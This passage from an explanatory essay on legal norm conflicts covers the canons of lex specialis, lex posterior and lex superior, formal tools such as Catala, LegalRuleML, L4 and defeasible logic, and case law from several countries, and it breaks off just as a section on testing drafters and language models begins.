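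Blocking specificity requires a rule about rules, such as "if *x* is more specific than *y*, then *x* > *y*", together with exceptions. Conclusion 10 is vague about the effect of harm to third parties, so the programmer has to decide whether such harm only blocks the preference for the special norm or makes the general norm superior. In the first case, the program needs some other reason to choose between the norms. A defeater would express the first possibility and an ordinary defeasible rule the second.

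If we write A's promises in the two water treaties as conflicting rules about the reservoir, either one rule defeats the other or the program derives neither conclusion. Either result is wrong, because A owes water to both B and C. We therefore have to record to whom A owes each duty, so that "A owes B all the water" and "A owes C half the water" can both hold. The program can then derive that A will break at least one of them.

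Harmonization is harder to model because it changes what the rules mean before any ranking. A programmer could list interpretations of each treaty and have the program search for a compatible pair, but a lawyer would have to decide which interpretations the text supports. The program would also miss conflicts that fall only under Koskenniemi's broader definition, where one treaty frustrates another's aims without contradicting its rules.

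The ranking of lex specialis against lex posterior is the part least suited to a program. We can write both canons as rules and leave them unranked, as conclusion 6 seems to require, but then the program gives no answer when they conflict. A programmer could add a ranking after each judgment, with the court's reasons. This would record past decisions accurately, but judgments of the International Court of Justice bind only the parties to the case, so a tribunal in another regime could reasonably rank the canons the other way.

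## Writing the exceptions out: Catala, LegalRuleML and statutory drafting

Lawmakers can spare judges some of this trouble by stating which rule prevails. Article 103 of the UN Charter does this for treaties, and the Dutch Civil Code did it for contracts that were partly leases. Some lawyers and computer scientists want legislation, or at least the computer code that implements it, to do the same for every exception. The text or code would then show which rule gives way, so nobody would need a general canon to decide a case.

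### General rules first, exceptions later

Much of this work concerns tax law. Lawsky (2018) argued in *A Logic for Statutes* that standard formal logic models at least some statutory reasoning poorly, and that default logic, which Prakken borrowed from Reiter, models it better. Her main example was the US Internal Revenue Code, where a general rule typically comes before its exceptions.

Section 121 of the Code shows the pattern. People who sell their home owe no income tax on the gain if they owned it and used it as their main home for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs change this:

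- The tax-free gain is at most $250,000.
- For a married couple filing a joint return, the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the residence requirement, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years.
- For other couples, the limit is the sum of the limits that each spouse would have had if unmarried.
- Nobody can use the exemption twice within two years.
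- A widow or widower who sells within two years of the spouse's death can have the $500,000 limit if the couple met the conditions just before the death.

Lawsky's claim covers only the reasoning done after someone has settled what the words mean. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, objected that a complex statute such as the Code can't be reduced to rules. This is a serious objection to coding words like "gift" and "income", but a weak one to coding the limits in section 121, which are arithmetic with conditions attached. In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Lawsky (2024) accepts that some ambiguity will remain, and suggests that the program can ask users to decide for themselves what counts as a gift and then enter the amount.

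### How Catala works

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) turned Lawsky's idea into Catala, a programming language for statutes that describe calculations. Each paragraph of the statute appears directly above the code that implements it, so a lawyer can compare the two.

A Catala program gives each quantity, such as the maximum tax-free gain, a base definition with a condition, and a list of exceptions. To find the value, it checks the exceptions first:

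1. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception.
2. If none applies and the base condition holds, it uses the base definition.
3. If none applies and the base condition fails, the quantity has no value, and the program stops with an error if it needs one. (Yes-or-no questions are different, because their answer is "no" by default.)
4. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with an error and shows where they are.

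Exceptions can have exceptions of their own, which the program handles in the same way. The coder sets this tree of exceptions in advance, so the program never compares two rules by date, rank or specificity.

The main limits in section 121 look like this:

- **Base:** always ⇒ $250,000
- **Exception A:** joint return, conditions met ⇒ $500,000

Suppose Ana sells her home at a gain of $400,000. If she is single, only the base definition applies, so $250,000 is tax-free and she owes tax on the other $150,000. If she is married and the couple meets the conditions, exception A applies and the whole gain is tax-free. If the coder had forgotten to mark A as an exception, both definitions would apply to the couple and the program would stop.

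Now suppose Congress adds a limit for homes in flood zones:

- **Exception F:** home in a flood zone ⇒ $300,000

If Ana and her husband sell a home in a flood zone, both exceptions apply and the program stops. Lex specialis doesn't help, because each exception covers some sales that the other does not. Lex posterior would favour F, but Catala doesn't take dates into account. The coder has to make either F an exception to A, which gives the couple $300,000, or A an exception to F, which gives them $500,000.

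In the defeasible logic described earlier, two unordered rules block each other and the program draws no conclusion. An error is better for a tax office, because staff then know that something needs fixing. Merigoux and colleagues treat such an error as a sign of a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law.

### What the designers built

Merigoux and colleagues coded section 121 as far as the rule on widows and widowers in four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. This was about 15 percent of the section, including its most used exceptions. They concluded that a small team could code the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years, but part of one section is weak evidence for that estimate.

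They also coded French family benefits, which depend on a household's children, income and location. The rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code, plus various executive orders, and the program came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Its results matched the official online simulator in the cases they could compare. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, which is public as part of the OpenFisca project. They found that the code left out an exception to the income cap on family benefits, which does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. The code changed after they reported it.

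Housing benefits were a larger project. According to Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, more than 5.5 million recipients share about €18 billion a year. The researchers couldn't see Cristal, the official program that calculates the benefits, so they wrote their own version from the law and talked to the ministry officials who draft that law. *Rules, Computation and Politics* identifies three types of small, usually unnoticed choices in this kind of programming.

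Some of these choices concern dates. Someone born on 29 February 2004 turns 21 in 2025, which has no 29 February, so a program has to treat her as 21 from either 28 February or 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) found that three articles used in the housing program compare a person's age with a fixed limit. Catala now lets the coder specify how to round dates, and the coder should justify the choice by citing a legal source or an interpretation.

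Catala reports a conflict only when a case triggers it, so an error could go unnoticed until a real applicant's case does so. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that looks for such cases in advance by running the program on many automatically generated households, each chosen to take a different path through the rules.

By September 2026, Catala had reached version 1.1.0, and according to OCaml's *package catala*, it can produce a PDF of the program for lawyers to review. But the French benefit programs are reconstructions that researchers wrote alongside the official ones. They show that people can write complicated benefit law in this form and find mistakes by doing so, but not how well a government agency could maintain such a program through years of amendments.

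### Marking up rules with LegalRuleML

Catala is designed for calculations, while LegalRuleML is a format for marking up legal rules of any kind so that different programs can exchange them. It comes from OASIS, an organisation that develops standards for sharing information. Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, describe the three parts of a document:

- **Metadata** records the legal sources, the authorities behind them, the jurisdiction and the relevant dates.
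- **Context** links this information to particular rules, because a rule's interpretation can vary with place and time.
- **Statements** contain the rules, facts, penalties and overrides.

In LegalRuleML, each rule can have a strength that marks it as a strict rule, a defeasible rule or a defeater, as in defeasible logic. An override statement names two rules and specifies which one prevails if both apply.

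Lam and Hashmi use a sample sales contract. Special orders carry a 5 percent surcharge, but premium customers don't pay it. Premium customers also get a 5 percent discount, except on goods in a promotion. In simplified form:

- *r*₁: special order ⇒ surcharge
- *r*₂: special order, premium customer ⇒ ¬surcharge
- *r*₃: premium customer ⇒ discount
- *r*₄: promotion ⇒ ¬discount

The override statements make *r*₂ superior to *r*₁ and *r*₄ superior to *r*₃. A specificity test would rank *r*₂ above *r*₁ without an override statement, but it would leave *r*₃ and *r*₄ tied because they overlap only in part. Under the contract, the promotion rule is clearly meant to prevail, and the override statement gives it priority however the coder phrased the rules.

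Conclusions can't be derived directly from LegalRuleML documents, so Lam and Hashmi translate the documents into defeasible logic. Norms that define terms become strict rules and norms that regulate behaviour become defeasible rules, unless the document specifies otherwise. Override statements become the superiority relation. A reasoning program called SPINdle derives the conclusions. Lam and Hashmi tested the translation on a 2016 telecommunications consumer code with 84 norms and 10 override statements, which became 84 rules and 10 entries in the superiority relation.

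The metadata records who issued each rule and when, which is much of what lex superior and lex posterior need. However, this translation takes the superiority relation only from the override statements, so someone has to state each priority explicitly. SPINdle doesn't keep the metadata either, so a document exported back into LegalRuleML no longer includes it.

*How Argumentation Theory Can Be Used in Automating Reasoning about Conflicts* suggests using each rule's issuer and date to resolve conflicts. In Flora-2, a logic programming language, programmers can choose or write the theory that determines which rules defeat others. They could tag each rule with its issuer and date, add the canons of their jurisdiction, and let the program find the overrides. The article leaves open how reliable this would be. This approach would also bring general canons back at run time. In a more cautious version,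 the program would only propose override statements, which a lawyer would accept or reject.

### "Subject to" and "despite"

Legislators have long written override statements in ordinary words. In *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022), Lim, Mahajan and colleagues study two of the most common phrases, "subject to" and "despite", for L4, a language for coding legal rules that they are developing at Singapore Management University. "Notwithstanding" means the same as "despite", and "except as provided in" the same as "subject to".

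Their example is rule 34 of Singapore's professional conduct rules for lawyers. Under paragraph (1), lawyers must not accept an executive appointment associated with various kinds of business, including:

- (a) a business that detracts from the dignity of the profession, and
- (b) a business that materially interferes with their main work as a lawyer.

Under certain conditions, paragraph (5) lets a locum solicitor, who stands in for other lawyers, accept an executive appointment in a business that provides no legal services. It applies "despite" paragraph (1)(b) but "subject to" paragraph (1)(a) and (c) to (f), so it prevails over (1)(b) and gives way to the rest of the list.

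"Subject to" and "despite" express the same ordering, and L4 rewrites every "despite" as a "subject to" in the other rule. "Subject to" appears in the losing rule and "despite" in the winning one, each referring to the other rule. Because paragraph (5) uses both, the drafter could add it without changing paragraph (1). With only "subject to", the drafter would have had to amend paragraph (1)(b).

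| Device | Where the priority appears | Which rule mentions the other |
|---|---|---|
| "Subject to" | in the losing rule | the loser mentions the winner |
| "Despite", "notwithstanding" | in the winning rule | the winner mentions the loser |
| Catala exception | in the winning rule | the winner refers to the definition it overrides |
| LegalRuleML override | in a separate statement | neither |

"Despite" is more convenient for drafters, but "subject to" is more helpful to readers. With "despite", a lawyer who reads only paragraph (1)(b) gets no hint that locum solicitors may be exempt. Software could solve this by displaying each rule with the rules that override it.

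Stating exceptions separately also makes code easier to amend, as Poole argued for defaults. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, a guide to L4, adds that if exceptions are merged into the general rule's conditions, every amendment requires reworking those conditions, and the change in the code no longer resembles the change in the law.

Suppose a locum solicitor meets the conditions in paragraph (5), but the job would both interfere with her legal work and detract from the dignity of the profession. Paragraph (1)(a) defeats paragraph (5), so she must refuse the job. If she accepts it, the wording still leaves open whether she has broken (1)(b) as well as (1)(a).

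In one of Lim and colleagues' formal versions of "despite", paragraph (5) disables (1)(b) whenever the conditions of (5) hold, even if another rule has defeated (5), so she has broken only one rule. Under their definition of "subject to", a rule can defeat another only if it is itself in force. If "despite" worked the same way, (5) couldn't disable (1)(b), and she would have broken two rules. The text doesn't settle which reading applies, and the choice could affect her penalty.

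Written priorities can also be circular. Lim and colleagues invent three speed limits for cars: 90 km/h on workdays, 130 on highways and 320 for sports cars on highways. The highway rule applies despite the workday rule, and the sports car rule applies despite the highway rule but subject to the workday rule. Each rule therefore overrides one of the others and is overridden by the other. L4 detects the circle and rejects the rules.

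L4 can also search for conflicts that the drafter missed. Lim and colleagues gave it speed limit rules with no stated priorities and asked it to prove that every car has a single speed limit on a given road and day. The proof failed, and the software produced a counterexample in which a car on a highway on a workday had limits of both 90 and 130. A drafter could then add the missing "despite" before the rules are enforced.

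### When the text is silent

In the park example, one norm bans vehicles and another lets ambulances on duty enter, but neither mentions the other. A Catala programmer would naturally code the ambulance norm as an exception, which applies lex specialis. Given two equally specific norms from 1990 and 2005, she would probably let the newer one prevail, which applies lex posterior. She is still using the canons, but she applies them when she writes the code, to all future cases at once and perhaps without realising it.

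The standard reply is that the choice is now visible. Merigoux (2022) explains in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that computers can't reason about law, so the programmer is responsible for making a program follow its letter and intent. If the code marks every exception, a lawyer can check each one against the paragraph of law above it. Lawsky adds that tax forms already resolve ambiguities and errors in the law without telling taxpayers, whereas code could include a note wherever the coder had to choose. A taxpayer whose bill depended on that choice could then see and challenge it.

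This seems right, but it depends on lawyers noticing mistakes when they read the code. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short briefing, the students read part of section 121 and its Catala code, in which the researchers had reversed a comparison sign. After a question session, seven students were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the mistake. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but it also means that five people approved code containing an error they had missed. Experienced American tax lawyers might do much better, since the students were reading foreign law, but we would need to test them. The test should include a wrongly chosen exception as well as a reversed sign, because the wrong exception would look like good code.

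It would be better for the legislature to make these choices itself. Lawsky proposes that Congress code tax bills while drafting them, because drafters would have to resolve many ambiguities before the code could run. This would move some decisions from the tax authorities and courts back to Congress. Her example is a tax credit for dependents that Congress created in 2017 for the years 2018 to 2025. Some dependents qualified only if they earned less than the "exemption amount", which another provision of the same law set at $0 for those years. None of them could have qualified until the tax authorities corrected the error. The canons would not have helped, because the two provisions had the same date and rank and didn't contradict each other, but a simple test of the code would have revealed the problem.

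Lawsky expects that once the law is coded, private firms could search it for combinations of provisions that reduce tax in ways Congress never intended. Part of her answer is that the government should run the same search first. In *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Marks (2026) reviews a later article of hers on inconsistencies in legal languages and describes the Internal Revenue Code as full of overlapping provisions and gaps. Both searches would therefore probably find many such combinations.

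Even careful drafters can't write out every exception. They would have to search all existing law for conflicts, and later legislatures would create new ones. Drafters sometimes write instead that a provision applies "despite any other law". If conflicting statutes from 1990 and 2005 both contain that phrase, each has priority over the other by its own terms, so the priorities are circular, as in the speed limit example. A court would still need a canon such as lex posterior to choose between them.

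Lex superior is the hardest canon to replace with written exceptions. A clause that makes a statute "subject to the constitution" only restates the canon for that statute, without specifying which provisions are overridden or in which cases. The canon would also be hard to express as a Catala exception, because an exception has to supply a value to replace the one it overrides. If a constitution forbids discrimination against unmarried couples, a court might strike down the $500,000 limit for married couples or extend it to everyone, and the ban on discrimination doesn't determine which number the coder should enter.

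## When the canons disagree or are silent

Two canons can favour different norms, and sometimes no canon favours either. A judge who relies on the canons therefore has to decide whether specificity matters more than date, which a coder who ranks every pair of rules by hand never has to do.

When two norms conflict, each canon favours one, the other or neither, so the three canons allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. In 14 of them, at least one canon favours one norm and none favours the other. In 12, at least one canon favours each norm, which is a second-order conflict. In the remaining combination, no canon favours either norm, which is a second-order gap.

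| Verdicts | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three canons agree | 2 | A 2005 statute lets ambulances into parks; a 1990 by-law bans all vehicles |
| Two agree, one is silent | 6 | A 2005 statute bans vehicles; a 1990 by-law permits them |
| One gives a verdict, two are silent | 6 | The council's 1990 permission and its 2005 ban |
| Two disagree, one is silent | 6 | An old federal act on ships and a newer state commercial code |
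| Two stand against one | 6 | Article 51 of Italy's 1948 constitution and Law 91 of 1992 |
| All three are silent | 1 | Stopping at red lights and in military zones, both in one traffic code |

These counts don't show how often each situation comes up in court. A clash between rank and specificity alone must be rare, because norms from different bodies seldom share a date. When Charlie invoked Law 91 to join the Italian army, the norm he relied on was both later and more specific, and only its rank counted against it.

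### Bobbio's answers

The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio treated the insufficiency of the canons and the conflict between them separately in *Teoria do Ordenamento Jurídico*, the Portuguese edition of a book he published in 1960. He took the conflicts in pairs:

- **Rank against date.** Rank prevails. If a statute could override an older constitution just by being newer, the constitution would not really be higher.
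- **Specificity against date.** Specificity prevails, so a later general law leaves an earlier special one standing. The Brazilian police trainees kept their 80 percent salary in this way. Bobbio thought this answer less secure than the one about rank and date.
- **Rank against specificity.** Bobbio found no reliable answer.

He saw the conflict between lex superior and lex specialis as a clash between order, which rank protects, and justice, which requires law to treat different cases differently. In theory he favoured lex superior, because constitutional principles are general and would soon have no content if any special statute could override them. But because they are general, they also have to be adapted to new situations, and he observed that in practice a special statute often wins.

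In some of these cases, the lower norm prevails because the higher one permits the exception. The Italian constitution guarantees free movement but allows the law to limit it for reasons of health or security, so a quarantine statute can keep people at home without anyone having to rank specificity above rank. It remains doubtful whether specificity overrides rank when the constitution grants a right without mentioning exceptions and a court allows one anyway.

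In *Modeling conflicts between legal rules*, the computer scientist Zurek works mainly from Polish law and applies rank first, then specificity, then date. As a last resort he adds an "argument from social importance", under which the norm that protects the more important value prevails. Lawyers rarely use this argument, and when they do it is mostly in the higher courts. Zurek reports no clear view in the literature on whether rank or specificity should prevail when they conflict. One of his sources accepts that a statute can be an exception to a constitutional norm, or a local law to a national one, but doesn't explain when. He adopts the fixed order anyway, for the sake of the model.

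### Rules that legal systems have adopted

The Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law explicitly ranks lex specialis above lex posterior for contradictory decrees, meaning decisions about particular people or cases. Under canon 53 (the Code's articles are also called canons, in a different sense from ours), the more specific decree prevails on whatever it specifically covers, and if the two are equally specific, the later one prevails. For example, if in 2010 a bishop allows one priest to live outside the parish house, and in 2012 he orders all the clergy of the parish to live in it, the priest may stay where he is.

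For general laws, canon 20 is similar but lets the legislator override the ranking. A universal law doesn't displace an older law for a particular place or group unless it expressly provides for this, so a diocese's special rule can survive a later and higher general one. But under canon 135, a lower legislator can't validly make a law that contradicts higher law, so the same diocesan rule would be invalid if it were made after the general one. Canon law therefore resolves Bobbio's hardest case, a conflict between a higher general norm and a lower special one, differently depending on which norm is older.

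English law has traditionally given priority to the later statute, and *A Tale of Two Supremacies, Four Greengrocers, A Fishmonger* (2003) says that British lawyers learned to compare statutes only by date. But English courts also presume that later general words don't repeal earlier special legislation, as Lord Selborne stated in *The Vera Cruz* in 1884.

The larger departure is the protection of constitutional statutes from implied repeal, which goes back to the Queen's Bench Division's *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002). The European Communities Act 1972 let ministers amend statutes by regulation to implement European law, and ministers had used this power to require metric units. Traders who sold food by the pound argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, which allowed pounds, had impliedly repealed part of the power. Lord Justice Laws found no conflict between the two statutes,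 and added that the 1972 Act was in any case a constitutional statute and so protected from implied repeal.

McGarry's *Constitutional statutes* lists some of the judge's other examples, including Magna Carta and the Human Rights Act 1998. A statute belongs in this group if it governs the relationship between citizens and the state in a general way, or changes the scope of fundamental rights. Parliament passes these statutes by the ordinary procedure and can repeal them the same way, as long as it makes its intention clear.

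A 2023 case suggests that this protection may be limited. The claimants argued that the Acts of Union of 1800 guaranteed people in Northern Ireland equal terms of trade with the rest of the UK, and that Parliament couldn't override the guarantee without express or specific words. According to Green (2023), the Supreme Court was unimpressed by the argument from *Thoburn*. Later legislation had made other enactments subject to the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the Court treated this as a clear answer even though the provision didn't name the Acts of Union. An article for the Brexit Institute discusses what the ruling means for the Acts of Union 1707, which joined England and Scotland.

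Swiss courts have faced this question in conflicts between treaties and statutes. According to legalanthology.ch, the Federal Supreme Court gave a treaty the same rank as a statute in a 1933 case about gramophone records and applied lex posterior. Forty years later, Ernst Schubert, an Austrian living in Vienna, wanted to buy more land beside Lake Maggiore. An 1875 treaty gave Austrians the same property rights as the Swiss, but a 1961 federal decree required people living abroad to obtain a permit, and the authorities refused him one. He argued that the treaty was lex specialis.

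Schubert lost the 1973 case because the judges concluded from the parliamentary debates that parliament had knowingly accepted a conflict with the treaty. According to legalanthology.ch's *The Primacy of Domestic Law*, the decision means that national law takes precedence when the legislature accepts a conflict with international law. After the decision, Austria stopped applying its side of the treaty.

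A strict test of specificity probably couldn't have helped Schubert. The treaty covered Austrians wherever they lived, and the decree covered people living abroad whatever their nationality, so the two norms overlapped only in part.

The court later added an exception for human rights. In a 1999 case about seized propaganda of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, it held that a federal statute can't apply if it violates a human rights treaty that binds Switzerland. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz (2025), the Swiss Federal Office of Justice, the Schubert practice also doesn't apply to a statute older than the treaty, since the legislature couldn't have knowingly departed from a treaty that didn't exist. The standard formula, which Münger and Gerny (2024) quote from a 2012 judgment, gives international law priority over later statutes except in the Schubert case. Swiss lawyers still ask whether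 the practice survives, as in the title of *Völkerrecht und Landesrecht* (2023).

In the defeasible logic described earlier, the Swiss position needs three rules about a treaty *t* and a statute *s*:

- **Treaty rule:** *t* is a treaty, *s* is a statute ⇒ *t* > *s*
- **Schubert rule:** *s* is later than *t*, parliament knowingly departed from *t* ⇒ *s* > *t*
- **Human rights rule:** *t* is a human rights treaty ⇒ *t* > *s*

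In Swiss law, a treaty normally prevails over a statute. Under the Schubert rule, however, a later statute prevails if parliament knowingly departed from the treaty, unless the treaty protects human rights. No single ordering of rank, specificity and date would reproduce these results. The English position is similar, except that English courts look for the legislature's intention in the words of the later statute, whereas Swiss judges also read the parliamentary debates.

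### A ship, a federal act and a state code

A program that reasons about such rankings needs rules for deciding which canon prevails, as well as which norm prevails. Gerhard Brewka shows how this works in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, using a case from Thomas Gordon, who researches law and artificial intelligence.

A lender has a security interest in a ship, meaning a claim on the ship if the borrower doesn't pay. She wants to know whether this interest is "perfected", which broadly means good against other creditors. She has possession of the ship, but nobody has filed a financing statement. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, possession is enough. Under the Ship Mortgage Act, which is federal, only filing counts. The Code is newer and the Act is higher. In our notation:

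- **Code:** possession ⇒ perfected
- **Act:** ship, no statement filed ⇒ ¬perfected
- **Lex posterior:** *x* is newer than *y* ⇒ *x* > *y*
- **Lex superior:** *x* is federal, *y* is state law ⇒ *x* > *y*

The logic proceeds in rounds, applying a rule only if no opposing rule could still succeed. It disregards an opposing rule once it has established that the opposing rule ranks lower and that applying the stronger rule would block it.

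In the first round the program derives only the facts of the case. The Code and the Act conflict, and the logic has no ranking between them. Lex posterior would rank the Code higher and lex superior would rank the Act higher, so these two rules conflict too. The second round adds nothing, and the program stops without determining whether the interest is perfected.

Now Brewka adds one statement, that lex superior outranks lex posterior here:

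1. The program derives the facts and the new statement.
2. It disregards lex posterior, so lex superior establishes that the Act ranks above the Code.
3. It disregards the Code, so the Act establishes that the interest is not perfected.
4. It finds nothing new and stops.

In Brewka's example, the lender loses because she did not file. If Brewka had ranked lex posterior above lex superior, the lender would have won, so the logic does not determine the order of the canons. In American law, the Constitution sets the order by making federal law prevail over state law, whichever is newer. The Uniform Commercial Code also avoided the conflict by excluding security interests governed by a federal statute, and its official comment gave the Ship Mortgage Act as an example.

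Two statutes may also each give the other precedence. Brewka's logic then derives neither ranking but still allows conclusions about everything else. In his earlier system, from 1994, such a pair could leave the program with no acceptable set of conclusions about anything, so one badly drafted pair of clauses could make a whole legal database useless.

The improvement can also be computed quickly, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of rules, although that number can be large. Brewka requires rankings to be transitive, and stating this for every triple of 100 named rules takes a million instances, so he recommends generating instances only when needed.

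### Arguing about the order

Someone still has to assert that lex superior outranks lex posterior, and opponents may dispute it. *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning* (Prakken and Sartor, 1996) treats priorities as conclusions that people can argue for and defeat like any others. Brewka notes that a preliminary version of his paper led to Prakken and Sartor's way of handling preferences.

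A proof is a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent's claim is justified if she can leave the opponent without a reply, however he attacks it. She has the harder task, because she may not repeat an argument and he only needs a counterargument that she hasn't shown to be weaker.

Suppose the proponent claims that the interest isn't perfected because nobody filed a statement. The opponent answers that the lender's possession perfected it under the Code. The proponent argues that the Act prevails because it is federal, and the opponent replies that the Code prevails because it is newer. If the proponent knows only these two canons, she loses at this point. But if she can argue that rank matters more than date, because a state could otherwise undo an act of Congress by legislating after it, she wins unless the opponent can give a reason to the contrary.

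Allowing argument about which canon takes priority seems closer to what lawyers do than a fixed list, because the answer can depend on the case. A Swiss lawyer could argue that parliament knew about the treaty, and her opponent could dispute the evidence. The logic also allows arguments about how to rank the rankings, and so on without limit. In practice, a debate ends when one side runs out of arguments or the highest court has ruled.

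### A fixed order that goes round in a circle

Programmers may still prefer a fixed order such as Zurek's, since it resolves all 12 second-order conflicts between two norms. With three norms it can fail. Take three statutes of equal rank that set time limits for going to court:

- **A** (1990): claims about house rents, five years
- **B** (2000): claims about documents signed on Sundays, one year
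- **C** (2010): claims about contracts of any kind, three years

A tenant signed a rent contract on a Sunday, and all three limits apply to his claim. We compare the norms by specificity first and by date where specificity gives no verdict, which is also the order in canon 53:

| Pair | Specificity | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Every house rent is a contract, so A is more specific | A |
| C and B | Neither contains the other, since wills are not contracts and many people sign on Mondays | C, as the later |
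| B and A | Neither contains the other | B, as the later |

A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. If a judge eliminates norms in pairs, the result depends on which pair she compares first. If she starts with A and C, she drops C, then A, and the tenant has one year. Starting with C and B gives him five years, and starting with B and A gives him three.

Plain defeasible logic doesn't allow a circular ordering. If we applied its proof test anyway, each limit would be defeated by another, and the tenant would have no limit. Brewka's logic yields no ranking among the three norms, even if we add that specificity outranks date, because any two of the rankings imply the reverse of the third by transitivity.

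Putting date first would remove the circle, because dates have a fixed order, and the tenant would have three years. But every new general law would then displace all older special laws that conflict with it, which is what lawyers want lex specialis to prevent.

Another repair first discards every norm that a more specific one overrides, then applies the latest of those that remain. This discards C and leaves A and B, so the tenant has one year under B. The result is odd because A, a special law that gives tenants five years, leaves him worse off. Without A, he would have three years under C, which is later than B.

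Precedence can run in a circle because specificity compares some pairs of norms and not others. Rank can have the same effect. Suppose a national ministry outranks its own agency but neither outranks a regional council. A ministry rule of 1990 prevails over an agency rule of 2010 by rank, the agency rule prevails over a council rule of 2000 because it is later, and the council rule prevails over the ministry rule for the same reason. Such circles are probably rare, since they need at least three overlapping norms with dates in a particular order. A program that applies a fixed order of canons to thousands of norms should still check for them, as L4 does with written priorities.

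We could also question whether date should settle partial overlaps so firmly. Quintero, in slides for a talk in Chile, treats lex posterior in these cases as only a presumption. The legislature may have meant the newer rule to replace the older one, or to supplement it and fit in with the existing law, and finding out which takes discretion or evidence from outside the text. If so, B no longer automatically beats A and the circle disappears, but the judge is left without a verdict between A and B.

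### When no canon gives a verdict

The canons leave a true gap only when two norms have equal rank and date and either overlap only in part or cover exactly the same cases. Constitutional principles are typical examples. Guastini points out that press freedom and privacy stand in the same document and overlap only in part, so none of the canons applies. German-speaking jurists sometimes speak of a collision gap, in which the two norms cancel each other and leave the case without any rule.

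Bobbio considered a further canon for such cases, under which a permission prevails over a duty or a ban. He saw that it was weak because a permission for one person often burdens another. A rule that frees a landlord from repairing the roof, for example, favours him but burdens his tenant. Where one norm commands what the other forbids, he thought they cancel out and the person is free to choose.

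Otherwise, Bobbio wrote, the judge can drop one norm, drop both, or keep both by correcting their meaning. He thought that interpreters usually try to keep both. This works well for the red light in the military zone, because a judge can read the ban on stopping as covering only drivers who choose to stop. That reading removes the conflict without ranking the norms.

Sometimes no reasonable reading fills the gap, and someone has to choose. In his later work, Kelsen would let the judge pick either norm for the case at hand. Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code is more demanding, requiring judges to decide by the rule they would make as legislators where statute and custom provide no answer. Judges still have discretion, but having to state a general rule makes it harder for them to favour one party.

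**Balancing** gives this choice some structure. Alexy proposes dividing the weight of one principle by the weight of the other. In simplified form, each weight is the product of three numbers:

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

*I* is how seriously a decision would interfere with the principle, *A* is the principle's abstract weight, and *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Interference counts as 1 if it is light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Suppose a newspaper wants to print a mayor's medical records. Publication would interfere seriously with privacy (4), and a ban would interfere moderately with press freedom (2). If *A* and *R* are the same for both principles, the result is 4 / 2 = 2, and privacy prevails because the result is greater than 1.

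Alexy's weight formula makes a judge show where she disagrees with a colleague, for instance about whether a ban is a moderate or a serious interference. But it doesn't supply the numbers, and if the interferences with both principles are serious, the result is exactly 1, a tie. Alexy treats a tie as room for discretion, so balancing can also leave a conflict unresolved.

Referral to the legislature, one of Relac's alternatives to lex posterior, avoids judicial choice. A French law of 1790 told the courts to address the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. This caused delay and meant that the legislature in effect decided individual cases. Under Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent or obscure can be prosecuted. Referral is more attractive as a supplement, where the judge decides the case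 and then reports the conflict so that the legislature can fix it for the future.

### What each view of the canons predicts

The views of the canons set out so far lead to different expectations about these cases:

| View | When canons disagree | When canons are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lex posterior follows from logic | Between norms of equal rank, the later prevails | An exception, a free choice or no norm at all |
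| Lex posterior follows from the power to make law | The later norm prevails over an older special one by the same lawmaker | No prediction |
| The canons are ordinary legal rules | Whatever order the country has adopted | Both norms stay valid until someone acts |
| The canons are presumptions about a rational legislator | The norm that the lawmaker probably wanted | She meant something compatible, so read the norms again |
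| Specificity is a principle of inference | The more specific norm prevails | No conclusion, which is correct |
| Lex superior orders sources | The higher norm prevails | Nothing to add between equal sources |
| The canons are techniques of interpretation | No fixed order, as the UN commission concluded | Harmonise the norms |

The Brazilian trainees, canon 53 and the English presumption about special statutes all give specificity priority over date. This counts against deriving lex posterior from the power to make law, although a defender can reply that the lawmaker can still displace the special norm expressly. The same examples fit the view that specificity is a principle of inference, but that view has trouble explaining why rank prevails over specificity, since a city council can't normally override a statute by writing a narrower by-law.

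The presumption of a rational legislator fits *Thoburn* and *Schubert* best, because both depend on whether parliament meant to override the older norm. It doesn't fit the Swiss exception for human rights, under which a treaty prevails over a statute even if parliament deliberately violated the treaty.

The view that the canons are ordinary legal rules allows all of these results, but this is weak support for the view, because it rules out almost nothing. It does predict that countries will differ, so a ranking shared by every legal system would be evidence against it. The best candidate for a universal ranking is lex superior over lex posterior, the answer Bobbio was surest of. But Switzerland is an exception, because its Federal Supreme Court must apply a federal statute even if it contradicts the constitution.

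## Do drafters, ordinary reasoners and language models follow the canons?

Three of the views make claims that we can test on people or machines. If the canons are presumptions about a legislator, people who draft statutes should work roughly as those presumptions describe. If specificity is a principle of inference, people without legal training should usually apply the more specific rule when two rules conflict. If applying the canons requires only the texts, their dates and their sources, anyone with this information should be able to do it. So should a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language.

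### Congressional staff

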